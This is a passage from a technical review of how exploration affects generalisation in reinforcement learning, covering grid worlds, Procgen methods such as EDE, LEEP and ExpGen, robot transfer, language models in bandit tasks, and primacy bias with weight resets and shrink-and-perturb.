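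Jiang and colleagues compared epsilon-greedy with an upper-confidence rule for choosing moves during training. The upper-confidence rule adds c√(ln t / N) to each entry, where t is the number of moves so far and N is the number of times the agent has made that move from that square. They tried ten settings of each rule, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and compared the settings that did best in the test. Both learners quickly mastered the training task. In the test, the upper-confidence learner reliably found the best route, while the epsilon-greedy learner did much worse and varied widely from run to run.

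This is largely because the best training route requires the correct move on only four squares, all in the top row, while the best test route requires it on eight, at least four of them below the top row. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the table lists right as the best move on every square in the left-hand column. The agent then has a 2.5% chance of moving down on each square, so its chance of going straight from the training corner to the test corner is about 1 in 2.6 million.

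The upper-confidence rule did best with c = 45. After 10,000 moves, its bonus is 13.7 for a move that the agent has made 100 times and 13.0 for one that it has made 110 times. This gap of about 0.6 is larger than the difference in true value between any two moves on the same square. The agent therefore tries all four moves about equally often on every square it visits and learns about the whole grid.

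Part of the epsilon-greedy learner's failure probably comes from the slow spread of information through its table, and not only from its pattern of visits. It did best in the test with ε = 0.9, the highest value tried. An agent that moved entirely at random would spend about four steps per episode in the test corner, so this learner must also have been there often. Its visits are less even, which matters because the experience that Q-learning needs is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest move. But Jiang and colleagues also tested algorithms that learn from a whole route at once, so that information about the goal reaches distant squares sooner. With only simple random exploration, these did better than epsilon-greedy Q-learning, though not as well as the upper-confidence learner.

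The learners used a lookup table instead of a neural network, and a lookup table cannot recognise that two squares are similar, so better representations cannot explain the result. The learners differed only in how they chose their moves, and hence in the data they collected. Jiang and colleagues found much the same on a larger grid, where wind sometimes blew the agent off course in the test but never in training.

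### Exploring where more play would help

In a video game, an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so it cannot rely on counting visits. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), which estimates uncertainty from disagreement among its network's five output heads. The heads start from different random weights and train on different batches of experience. For each action, every head predicts a range of possible future rewards, represented by 200 values.

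This makes it possible to separate epistemic uncertainty from inherent randomness. Here is a simplified example with two heads and two equally likely values per head:

| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Variance between heads | Inherent variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

The heads all predict that action A's return varies widely, so trying it again would teach the agent little. Their predictions for B differ, and trying it would help to show which is right. EDE scores each action by its average predicted return plus φ times the square root of the variance between heads, so it chooses B.

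The distinction between total and epistemic uncertainty is especially important when an agent trains on many levels. The same scene can lead to different rewards in different levels, and the agent does not know which level it is in. An agent that sought out every kind of uncertainty would keep returning to such scenes. In the Procgen experiments, agents that explored by total uncertainty did significantly worse than agents that explored by epistemic uncertainty, on both training and test levels.

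EDE also runs 64 copies of the agent, each with a different weight on uncertainty. In the published settings, the weights range from 0.5 to 18, so some copies keep exploring after the others have learned to play well. In ablation tests, the uncertainty bonus contributed more than the varied weights, and using both worked best.

On Procgen, EDE's median score across games was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends. It was competitive on average with IDAAC, then the leading method. These are the scores in five of the games for EDE and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy from its own recent play:

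| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In bigfish, EDE's advantage over PPO is 18.4 points on test levels and 18.3 on training levels, so the two algorithms have practically the same generalisation gap. In climber, EDE is 3.1 points ahead on training levels and only 0.1 ahead on test levels. The comparison is rough because the algorithms differ in more than exploration, but it suggests that EDE plays new levels better mainly because it learns the training levels better. Jiang and colleagues also consider this explanation and note that it is compatible with the one from the grid.

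EDE had a higher average test score than PPO in eight of the 16 games and a lower one in the other eight. It did particularly badly in chaser, maze, heist and miner, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the need for long-range planning. It hardly learned even the training levels in miner. It learned heist's training levels about as well as PPO did, but its test score there was 1.5, less than half of what random play earned in Keshari's experiments, although the evaluation procedures differed.

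For maze and heist, another approach is to change the behaviour that an agent learns from. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trained agents to imitate experts on 200 levels of each game, with 20 demonstrations per level. Some of the experts were "blindfolded", meaning that they could not see all the information about the task, so they had to explore. Agents that imitated either kind of expert came close to the maximum score on the training levels. With longer training, those that imitated the blindfolded experts kept improving on new levels, while the others got slightly worse. Agents that imitate blindfolded experts learn to explore, and they can use that skill on new levels too.

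The cleanest comparison for EDE comes from Crafter, a survival game in which every episode takes place in a newly generated world. Jiang and colleagues took an existing algorithm, Rainbow, and changed only its exploration. After a million steps, the scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 4.3% |
| PPO | 4.6% |
| DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game | 10.0% |
| Rainbow with EDE | 11.7% |
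| LSTM-SPCNN, a specialised and much larger network | 12.1% |

Better exploration therefore nearly tripled Rainbow's score. But Crafter has no separate test levels, so this result reflects how quickly an agent learns across many worlds, not how well it performs in new ones after training on a few. EDE also needs about 2.5 times as much computing time per step as QR-DQN.

### States that training can never reach

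In the 5×5 grid, the agent could have visited the test corner during training. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call such states reachable. An agent that simply memorised the right action in every reachable state would do perfectly on such a test, and they concede that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this. New Procgen levels are unreachable, because nothing the agent does in a training level can lead to them. It is harder to explain why exploring the training levels should help with states the agent could never have visited.

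Their answer uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks has a different background colour and starts at the end of a different arm. Suppose the red task starts at the top, so the correct move is always down. In the blue task it might always be left. An agent that has learned the best routes mostly sees four combinations of colour and correct direction, one per task. It can therefore solve all the training tasks by learning a rule for each colour, such as "on red, go down", but these rules are useless when the background is white.

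If the agent also visits the other arms in each task, it sees all 16 combinations of colour and direction. Colour no longer predicts the right move, so the agent has to use its position instead, which still works on a white background. Exploration has the same effect as data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images. But with data augmentation a programmer has to know beforehand which variations are harmless, whereas the agent discovers them by moving around.

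The Explore-Go method puts this into practice by starting each episode with a period of pure exploration, which ignores the reward. The length of this period is random, up to a fixed maximum. The main agent then takes over wherever the exploring agent ended up and learns only from what happens afterwards. In the coloured grid, with up to eight random moves at the start, Explore-Go learned more slowly than ordinary PPO. Both reached nearly optimal training performance, but over 100 runs Explore-Go did significantly better on the new background colour.

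On Procgen, where random moves would not take an agent far, Weltevrede and colleagues trained a separate agent to seek out novelty and let it explore for up to 200 steps per episode. Explore-Go showed no significant difference from PPO on test levels in 11 of the 16 games. It appeared to do better in three (bigfish, plunder and starpilot) and slightly worse in two (chaser and ninja). In the three games where it did better, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can reach a very different state without travelling far. This suggests that the exploring agent was poor at finding new states in the other games. Its steps, which average 100 per episode if the episode lasts long enough, count towards the training budget, but the main agent learns nothing from them.

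A wider range of states helps less if the agent learns the wrong values for them. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in Four Rooms, a grid whose doorways, start and goal change from task to task. They added random moves to the stored experience of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. Training performance hardly changed and generalisation improved slightly, but the estimated values of states in the training tasks became less accurate on average.

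Q-learning estimates the value of a move from the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. An isolated random move may lead to a state where the agent has never tried those actions, so their estimates are little more than guesses, and training on them can create new false patterns. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the main agent continues from the unfamiliar state and learns what its actions there lead to. In Four Rooms, Explore-Go gave more accurate values and clearly better generalisation than adding random moves. Weltevrede and colleagues also report gains with several other algorithms and benchmarks, mostly on tasks where the agent has to reach a particular state.

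### Exploring before the task is known

If an agent will later face many different tasks, it can explore first and learn the reward afterwards. Suppose a network can predict how much time a policy will spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value of that policy for any reward is then

Σ (predicted time in state s) × (reward in state s),

where the sum runs over all states. If a policy spends 10 units of time in one state and 2 in another, it is worth 20 when the rewards are 1 and 5, and 12 when both are 1. The network can compare policies for a new task without more training, provided that it has enough experience of the relevant states to predict the visits correctly.

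Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, trained such a system by having several versions of the network predict each policy's value, then following the policy whose predictions varied most. They tested it on 15 tasks for simulated bodies, such as a walker and a four-legged robot. The system needed less experience than a version that chose policies at random, and its final performance was similar or better. The advantage was smaller for the simulated cheetah, an easier case where random choices already worked fairly well.

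*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) took this approach from simulation to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Random exploration had not collected varied enough experience, especially of fast walking. The paper's method, FB-MEBE, estimates how common each past state is and favours rare ones when choosing the next goals. If one state is ten times rarer than another, it is up to about 100 times as likely to become a goal. On 17 simulated tasks in which the robot had to move at given velocities, FB-MEBE had the highest average score of the methods compared, and its advantage was clearest at high speeds.

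The physical robot then followed commands for speed, height and body angle without any further training. It could, for example, walk forward while keeping its body pitched at 15 degrees. Training also included a penalty for unnatural movements. Without it, simulated robots dragged their feet, which made the policies unsuitable for real hardware. The penalty alone made exploration worse, because robots could avoid it most easily by standing still. Hu and colleagues also varied friction and mass in the simulation, a common way of preparing a policy for the real world. They tested only the complete method on the robot, so the hardware results do not show how much exploration contributed to the transfer.

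Exploration can also continue on a real robot. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes robots that explore to measure physical quantities the simulator needs. *SimLauncher* (2025) uses a policy trained in simulation to guide a real robot's exploration and give it examples to learn from. In these cases the robot gathers data on how reality differs from the simulation, which it could not get by exploring in the simulator.

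### When exploration wastes the budget

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that exploration will not improve generalisation in every family of tasks. They suggest that it should not hurt, but it can when training time and network capacity are limited. If an agent will only ever face its training task, everything away from the best route is irrelevant once the agent has found that route, and learning about it uses up time and some of the network's capacity. The bottom-left corner of the 5×5 grid was irrelevant in this sense during training, and became important only because the test started there.

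In the tests on a four-legged robot, FB-MEBE did better than the methods it was compared with on tasks that required extreme body angles. On tasks with small angles, it did worse than some of them, including one that chose its policies at random. A robot that starts upright gets plenty of experience of small angles anyway. Hu and colleagues think FB-MEBE explored rare, extreme positions too much.

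The designers had already tried to limit such waste. For the velocity tasks, the agent looked only for rare values of forward and sideways speed, and ignored states in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. The designers had to add this limit themselves because a fall can also produce high speeds, and rewarding novelty alone would not separate a fall from a fast walk. They report that the agent still sometimes explored extreme states of no use for later tasks.

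## Agents acting in environments they have not seen

The agents in the last section explored to collect better training data. An agent can also explore after training, when it enters a new environment and does not know what works there. Ordinary training discourages this, because an agent that has mastered its training levels has nothing left to learn from them. Exploration at test time greatly improves performance in a few games, mostly ones with mazes, and makes little difference in many others. Language models also have to learn about unfamiliar tasks as they go, and in simple tests they often explore too little.

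### The zookeeper's map

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are. The robot can learn to read all the maps in its training zoos perfectly, so an algorithm that maximises training reward will make it rely on maps. But it may misread the maps in new zoos. If it reads only 85% of them correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

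If the robot trained in enough zoos, it would learn to read maps reliably and the problem would disappear. An image classifier with too little training would also misread maps, but it could do no better than give its most probable answer. The robot could find the otters another way, but training on reward doesn't teach it to.

### A partly hidden environment

The standard mathematical description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states, how each action changes the state, and the rewards. The agent sees the whole state in an MDP, but only part of it in a partially observed MDP (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training turns an MDP into a POMDP. The map shows where the otters are, but their location is partly hidden from a robot that cannot read the map reliably.

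To make this precise, let P(M) be a prior over possible environments M, and let P(M|D) be the updated probabilities after the agent has seen the training data D. Here M covers all the zoos together, including the correct way to read their maps. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw of M from P(M|D). M then stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent sees only s. If J_M(π) is the expected return, or total reward, of policy π in environment M, its return in the epistemic POMDP is

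J_po(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D).

Their proposition is that this equals the policy's expected return at test time. It follows almost directly from the definition but assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior P(M). PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any prior fixed in advance, and a poor prior only makes them loose. The proposition's equality is exact but can fail if the prior is wrong.

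A policy that is very probably optimal can still do badly on average. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an action earns 1 per step, but there is a 1% chance that it loses 200 per step instead. Always taking the action is 99% likely to be the best policy, yet it loses 1.01 per step on average. An agent that takes the action half the time and otherwise does nothing loses half as much.

In another of their examples, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always gives 0. The third action is not the best in either environment, but an agent without memory should always choose it, because the others lose 0.5 on average. An agent that can remember its rewards should instead explore if the episode is long enough, because trying the first action once loses 0.5 on average but reveals which action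 will earn 1 on every later step.

### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent guesses a picture's label until it gets it right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, with a limit of 20 guesses. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. It always chooses the label with the highest estimated value, and the picture does not change between guesses, so if its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess until it reaches the limit.

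Two alternatives to the DQN agent did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess. The other tried labels one by one, from most to least probable. The researchers had given the DQN agent the outcome of every possible guess for every training picture, so too little exploration during training cannot explain the difference.

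They also derived the best rule for an agent that cannot remember its earlier guesses. It should choose labels at random, with probabilities proportional to the square root of each label's chance of being correct. Suppose the agent gives one label a 90% chance and another 10%. The square roots are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so it should guess the first label 75% of the time:

| Rule | Average number of wrong guesses |
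|---|---|
| Always guess the more probable label | 2.0 |
| Guess either label with equal probability | 1.0 |
| Guess the more probable label 75% of the time | 0.6 |
| Eliminate labels that were wrong | 0.1 |

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly. Suppose a corridor forks ten times, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right end. An agent without memory should pick a side at random at the first fork and then keep turning the same way. It will reach the goal on half its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later forks, its success rate drops to 19%. An entropy bonus encourages randomness at every fork, whether or not the agent is uncertain there.

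The theory does not favour thorough exploration either. Ghosh and colleagues judge an agent by a single test episode, and they point out that this calls for more exploitation than in classical methods such as Thompson sampling, which incur early losses to find the best option in the long run. In the earlier problem, one action always gives 1 and another gives either +2 or −2, with equal probability. Trying the uncertain action loses 1 on average in the first round and gains 0.5 on average in each later round, so it is worthwhile only if there are more than three rounds. Thompson sampling would try it half the time even if there were only one round. The process of elimination also begins with the greedy choice and tries something else only after a failure.

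### Policies that disagree

Nobody can calculate P(M|D) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. LEEP gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. With two possible actions, if all four policies choose left with probability 90%, so does LEEP. If two give left 90% and the other two give right 90%, LEEP chooses each half the time. A penalty during training keeps the policies from differing too much from the combined one.

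In tests on four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, using 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in maze, heist and dodgeball, and about as well in bigfish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's score did not show this decline.

The benefit does not extend to most other games. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared LEEP and PPO on all 16. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO in three games and lower in 13. In miner, it hardly learned to play, scoring only 1.9 on the training levels against 11.3 for PPO. LEEP's weaker results may be partly because Ghosh and colleagues tuned the strength of its penalty on maze.

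### Exploring when the policies disagree

When its policies disagree, LEEP acts more or less at random, which is slow in a maze. Zisselman and colleagues developed ExpGen, which instead uses a policy trained to explore. They had found that agents trained to maximise reward easily memorise mazes. In one experiment, an agent could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, apparently by identifying the maze and following a memorised route, but did no better on new mazes than an untrained agent.

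They then trained agents to visit as many different places as possible. At each step the agent compares the current screen with the earlier ones from the same episode, and its reward is the logarithm of the distance to the second most similar. This behaviour carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. These are the shares of the training score that agents lost on new levels, after training on 200:

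| Game | Exploring agents | Reward-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploring agents had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except ninja. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of agent earn different rewards, and exploring agents had a gap of 7.7% in another set of maze runs in the same paper. They also explored the mazes thoroughly, reaching over 90% of the score of a hand-written rule that follows the right-hand wall.

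ExpGen combines one exploring policy with ten reward-seeking ones. At each step, each reward-seeking policy proposes an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, usually only a few, so that the agent might reach a place where the others agree. Randomising the number of steps prevents the agent from shuttling between two places because the exploring policy leads it away from one and the others lead it straight back. The number of policies that had to agree was six in maze and eight in heist. In five games it was one, which any proposal meets, so ExpGen should hardly have explored in those games.

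These are some of the scores on new levels, with IDAAC, previously the leading method, for comparison:

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 |

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new heist levels. In maze, it beat PPO by 0.5 points on training levels and 2.7 on new ones, so its gain there is mostly in generalisation. In bigfish, by contrast, EDE improved on PPO by about the same amount on training and new levels.

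Most of that gain also depends on how the agent explores. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random actions, the score on new mazes fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6. They also trained a single policy on mixtures of the exploration reward and the game's own reward, and the best mixture beat PPO but not ExpGen.

In plunder, the agent has a different problem, which is that new levels change the colours of objects. IDAAC does well there because it trains the network to ignore such details. A combination of ExpGen and IDAAC scored 23.6 in plunder and 7.8 in maze, so the two methods solve largely separate problems. Neither method did well in dodgeball.

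Zisselman and colleagues do not know why exploration generalises so well. They suggest that a policy trained without the game's rewards cannot have memorised where those rewards were. That would not explain why the policy also copes with new arrangements of walls, which they leave as an open problem. Exploring at test time in Procgen risks at most losing a level, but they warn that it can be dangerous where a wrong action could cause a disaster. They suggest adding a second group of networks to estimate the value of each action, and using those estimates to rule out unsafe exploratory actions.

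### Language models and slot machines

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task, so to learn from its choices it has to use the record of earlier actions and results in its prompt. Bandit problems are a simple test of whether it explores when it should.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that sometimes yield gold. Each condition had 200 games of 100 rounds. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models at the lowest temperature chose one planet in at least 80% of rounds in 90 to 97% of games. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3 to 9% of the time. Staying with one planet did not reduce their reward because the planets were equally good.

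When planet X yielded gold 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95 to 98% of rounds. They nearly always tried X first, so this result does not show that they would have found the better planet if it had been Y. Raising the temperature did not produce useful exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini chose X in only 65% of rounds.

The names of the options can matter more than the rewards. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The labels were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In one version of the task, the options were clothes to recommend. This table shows regret as a share of the maximum possible:

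| Learner | Random labels | "Highest" on the best option | "Highest" on the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With misleading labels, OLMo chose the worst option every time. In most text the word "highest" is a reliable guide, and a reward of 25 did not contradict the label because the model never saw the rewards for the other options. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten runs, but the differences are very large. When Austin and colleagues warned the models about the labels and told them to explore, the models explored more, which generally helped when the labels were misleading and hurt when they were accurate. The models also explored more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were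 the same.

Models show the same weakness in larger search problems. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of finding the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. With 48 queries, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting reached 72% of the maximum on average. A simple program that used 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range, and the rest near the best of those points, reached 97%. Models tended to settle on an early hill and search around it.

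In another task, the model searches a tree in which some branches start well but lead to poor results. GPT-5 reached 63% of the maximum in one run of 48 queries. The best of four independent runs of 12 queries each reached 94%. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting the budget cannot beat the best possible single run, so the improvement shows that the model used its long run poorly. More capable models released since then may do better.

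Agents can explore poorly even when no early reward tempts them to stop. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for a few rounds and then has to say which one is different. Only the final answer counts, so there is no early reward. People were right 61% of the time, and a perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time. The best models did about as well as people overall, and several drew conclusions from the evidence they had as well as people or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

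Longer reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poor choices of evidence by only 3.0 points. The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely to be the odd one out. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of earlier results, so its choices were varied but not informative.

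A model's stated intention to explore is also a poor guide to what it does. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but the strength of that intention predicted how new or unusual their choices were only when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. A standard bandit algorithm can instead do the exploring, with a language model suggesting options. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that when there were too many options to try, models were good at proposing a short list of promising ones for such an algorithm.

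### Training language models to explore

Training on bandits can teach a model a strategy that works on other bandits. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on five-armed bandits that lasted 50 rounds. One method rewarded the model for choosing the arm that an upper-confidence rule would have chosen. The trained models also did well in games of 300 rounds and with types of reward they had not seen in training. In the longer games, the average reward per round rose from 0.79 before training to 1.05, about the same as the rule they had imitated.

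But the trained model also became greedier. In 7.8% of games it never chose the best arm again after round 50, compared with 3.1% for the upper-confidence rule and none for the untrained model. With 64 games per method, that is five games against two, so the difference from the rule could be chance. The model's written reasoning supports the finding, however. The rule's bonus after t rounds, for an arm pulled N times, is C√(ln t / N). In 98% of its explanations, the model used

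C√(ln(N + 1) / N).

This bonus does not grow with time. With C = 0.5, an arm that the model has pulled twice keeps a bonus of 0.37 however long the game lasts. Under the correct formula, the bonus would be 0.70 after 50 rounds and 0.84 after 300, so the rule would eventually try the arm again. Chen and colleagues think the model learned the greedy version because the upper-confidence rule usually picks the arm with the best average late in a game. A model that only exploits therefore earns almost the same training reward.

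Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked examples of the calculation, sometimes transferred less well. A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards could be negative.

These tests all used bandits, so they do not show that a model trained to explore in one kind of task will explore in another. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training that explicitly encouraged exploration improved small models' performance on simulated household, science and crafting tasks, and that the models then benefited more from exploring before they started a task.

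Ordinary training on task rewards can narrow the range of solutions an agent tries. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tracked Pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Pass@8 rose greatly during training in household tasks and online shopping, but fell in the puzzles Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, which were unlike what the models had learned from text. The models had the most to discover in these puzzles, yet they had settled on a narrow set of solutions.

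## Networks that overfit their earliest data

What a network learns first can make it worse at learning from later data. Continuing from the current weights is a form of exploitation, because it builds on the solution that has worked so far. To counter this, researchers move the network away from those weights by adding noise, taking larger steps or resetting some weights to random values. These methods often help, although in some cases the problem turned out not to be overfitting.

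### Half the photographs first

A company that receives new data every day would like to update yesterday's network instead of training a new one. Warm starting means beginning from the weights of an earlier training run. To test it, Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split image collections into two random halves. They trained a network on one half until it converged, and then on both halves together. For comparison, they trained a network with fresh random weights on all the images from the start. These are some of the accuracies on held-out images (Adam is a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight):

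| Model and data | Optimiser | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are far below the 95% that ResNet-18 can reach, because Ash and Adams used a small fixed learning rate and no data augmentation. The warm-started ResNets fitted the training images as well as the freshly initialised ones did. The first half of the data was a random sample of the same collection, so it was not misleading. Warm-starting hardly harmed logistic regression, whose loss landscape has a single valley.

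Training on half the data for just a few epochs was enough to harm later generalisation. When Ash and Adams tried other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks generalised as well as networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their initial weights, so they had apparently caught up by forgetting the first round of training.

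### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they replaced every weight θ with

λθ + p,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number. Shrinking helps because a warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new ones. In a three-layer network with ReLUs and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the output scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. If there are two classes and the correct one was ahead by 10, it is now ahead by 2.16. Its probability falls from 99.995% to 90%, and the loss rises from 0.00005 to 0.11. The network still gives the same answer, but the old images affect its training again.

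In one experiment, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time. Multiplying its weights by λ = 0.6 and adding a little noise each time new images arrived made it as accurate as a network retrained from scratch each time, and it trained much faster. Adding noise without shrinking the weights worked less well. Enough noise to balance the gradients from old and new images also damaged what the network had learned, which made training much slower and still did not fully close the accuracy gap with the retrained network.

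In later tests, shrink and perturb sometimes beat a fresh start in VGG-16, a large image network, but brought only marginal gains in smaller networks (*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, 2025). *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) tested dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points in warm-started networks and by 10.1 points in fresh ones, so very little of the gain came from repairing the harm done by warm-starting.

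In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose taking larger steps instead of changing the weights directly. A step's effect depends on its size relative to the weights. An update of length 0.1 changes weights of norm 10 by 1%, but weights of norm 50 by only 0.2%, so a network becomes harder to change as its weights grow. They held the norm roughly constant and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. With these changes, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 no longer depended on whether the first phase had used 10%, 50% or all of the images.

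Lyle and colleagues suspect that the same process lets a network replace memorised answers during grokking. In modular addition, a network that had trained for several hundred thousand steps at a very low learning rate still generalised once they raised the rate to 0.01, but not when they raised it to 0.001. When they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, the network failed to generalise even at a high rate until they also shrank the normalisation's scale parameters. A network can evidently move a long way through weight space and find only other poor solutions.

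### The loop in reinforcement learning

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues define "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that harms later learning. They argue that this harm can compound because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so an agent that has learned poorly may go on to collect worse data.

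The agent begins by acting mostly at random and stores each experience in a replay buffer. It then trains on samples from the buffer, often with several updates for each new experience. It uses early experiences the most because they have been in the buffer longest. If the agent samples uniformly, the expected number of times it has used an experience from step i by step T is proportional to ln(T/i). After 100,000 steps, it has used an experience from step 100 about ten times as often as one from step 50,000. If its networks overfit its earliest experiences, it acts badly and adds poor data to the buffer, and training on these data makes it still harder to recover.

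Nikishin and colleagues tested how severely overfitting to early data could harm an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others, the critics, to estimate how good those actions are. After collecting 100 data points, they paused and updated the agent 100,000 times on those points, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after collecting almost a million more data points.

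Poor data may matter less than the loop suggests. In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh weights, the new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from them. In a task with rare rewards, another agent learned nothing although it had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts.

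Their remedy is to reset some or all layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. These are the average scores over the middle half of the runs, with the best settings for each method:

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
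| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. All these scores come from the environments the agents trained in, so they show better learning but don't directly measure performance in new environments.

### Wrong values for familiar situations

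Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the heavy early training on a simpler task, with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. The agents could still learn afterwards, but more early updates delayed learning for longer, and some runs got stuck. The critics' estimates were far too high, even for actions in the buffer. An overfitted critic's estimates should be accurate for those actions and wrong only for others, so Hussing and colleagues doubt that overfitting was the main problem.

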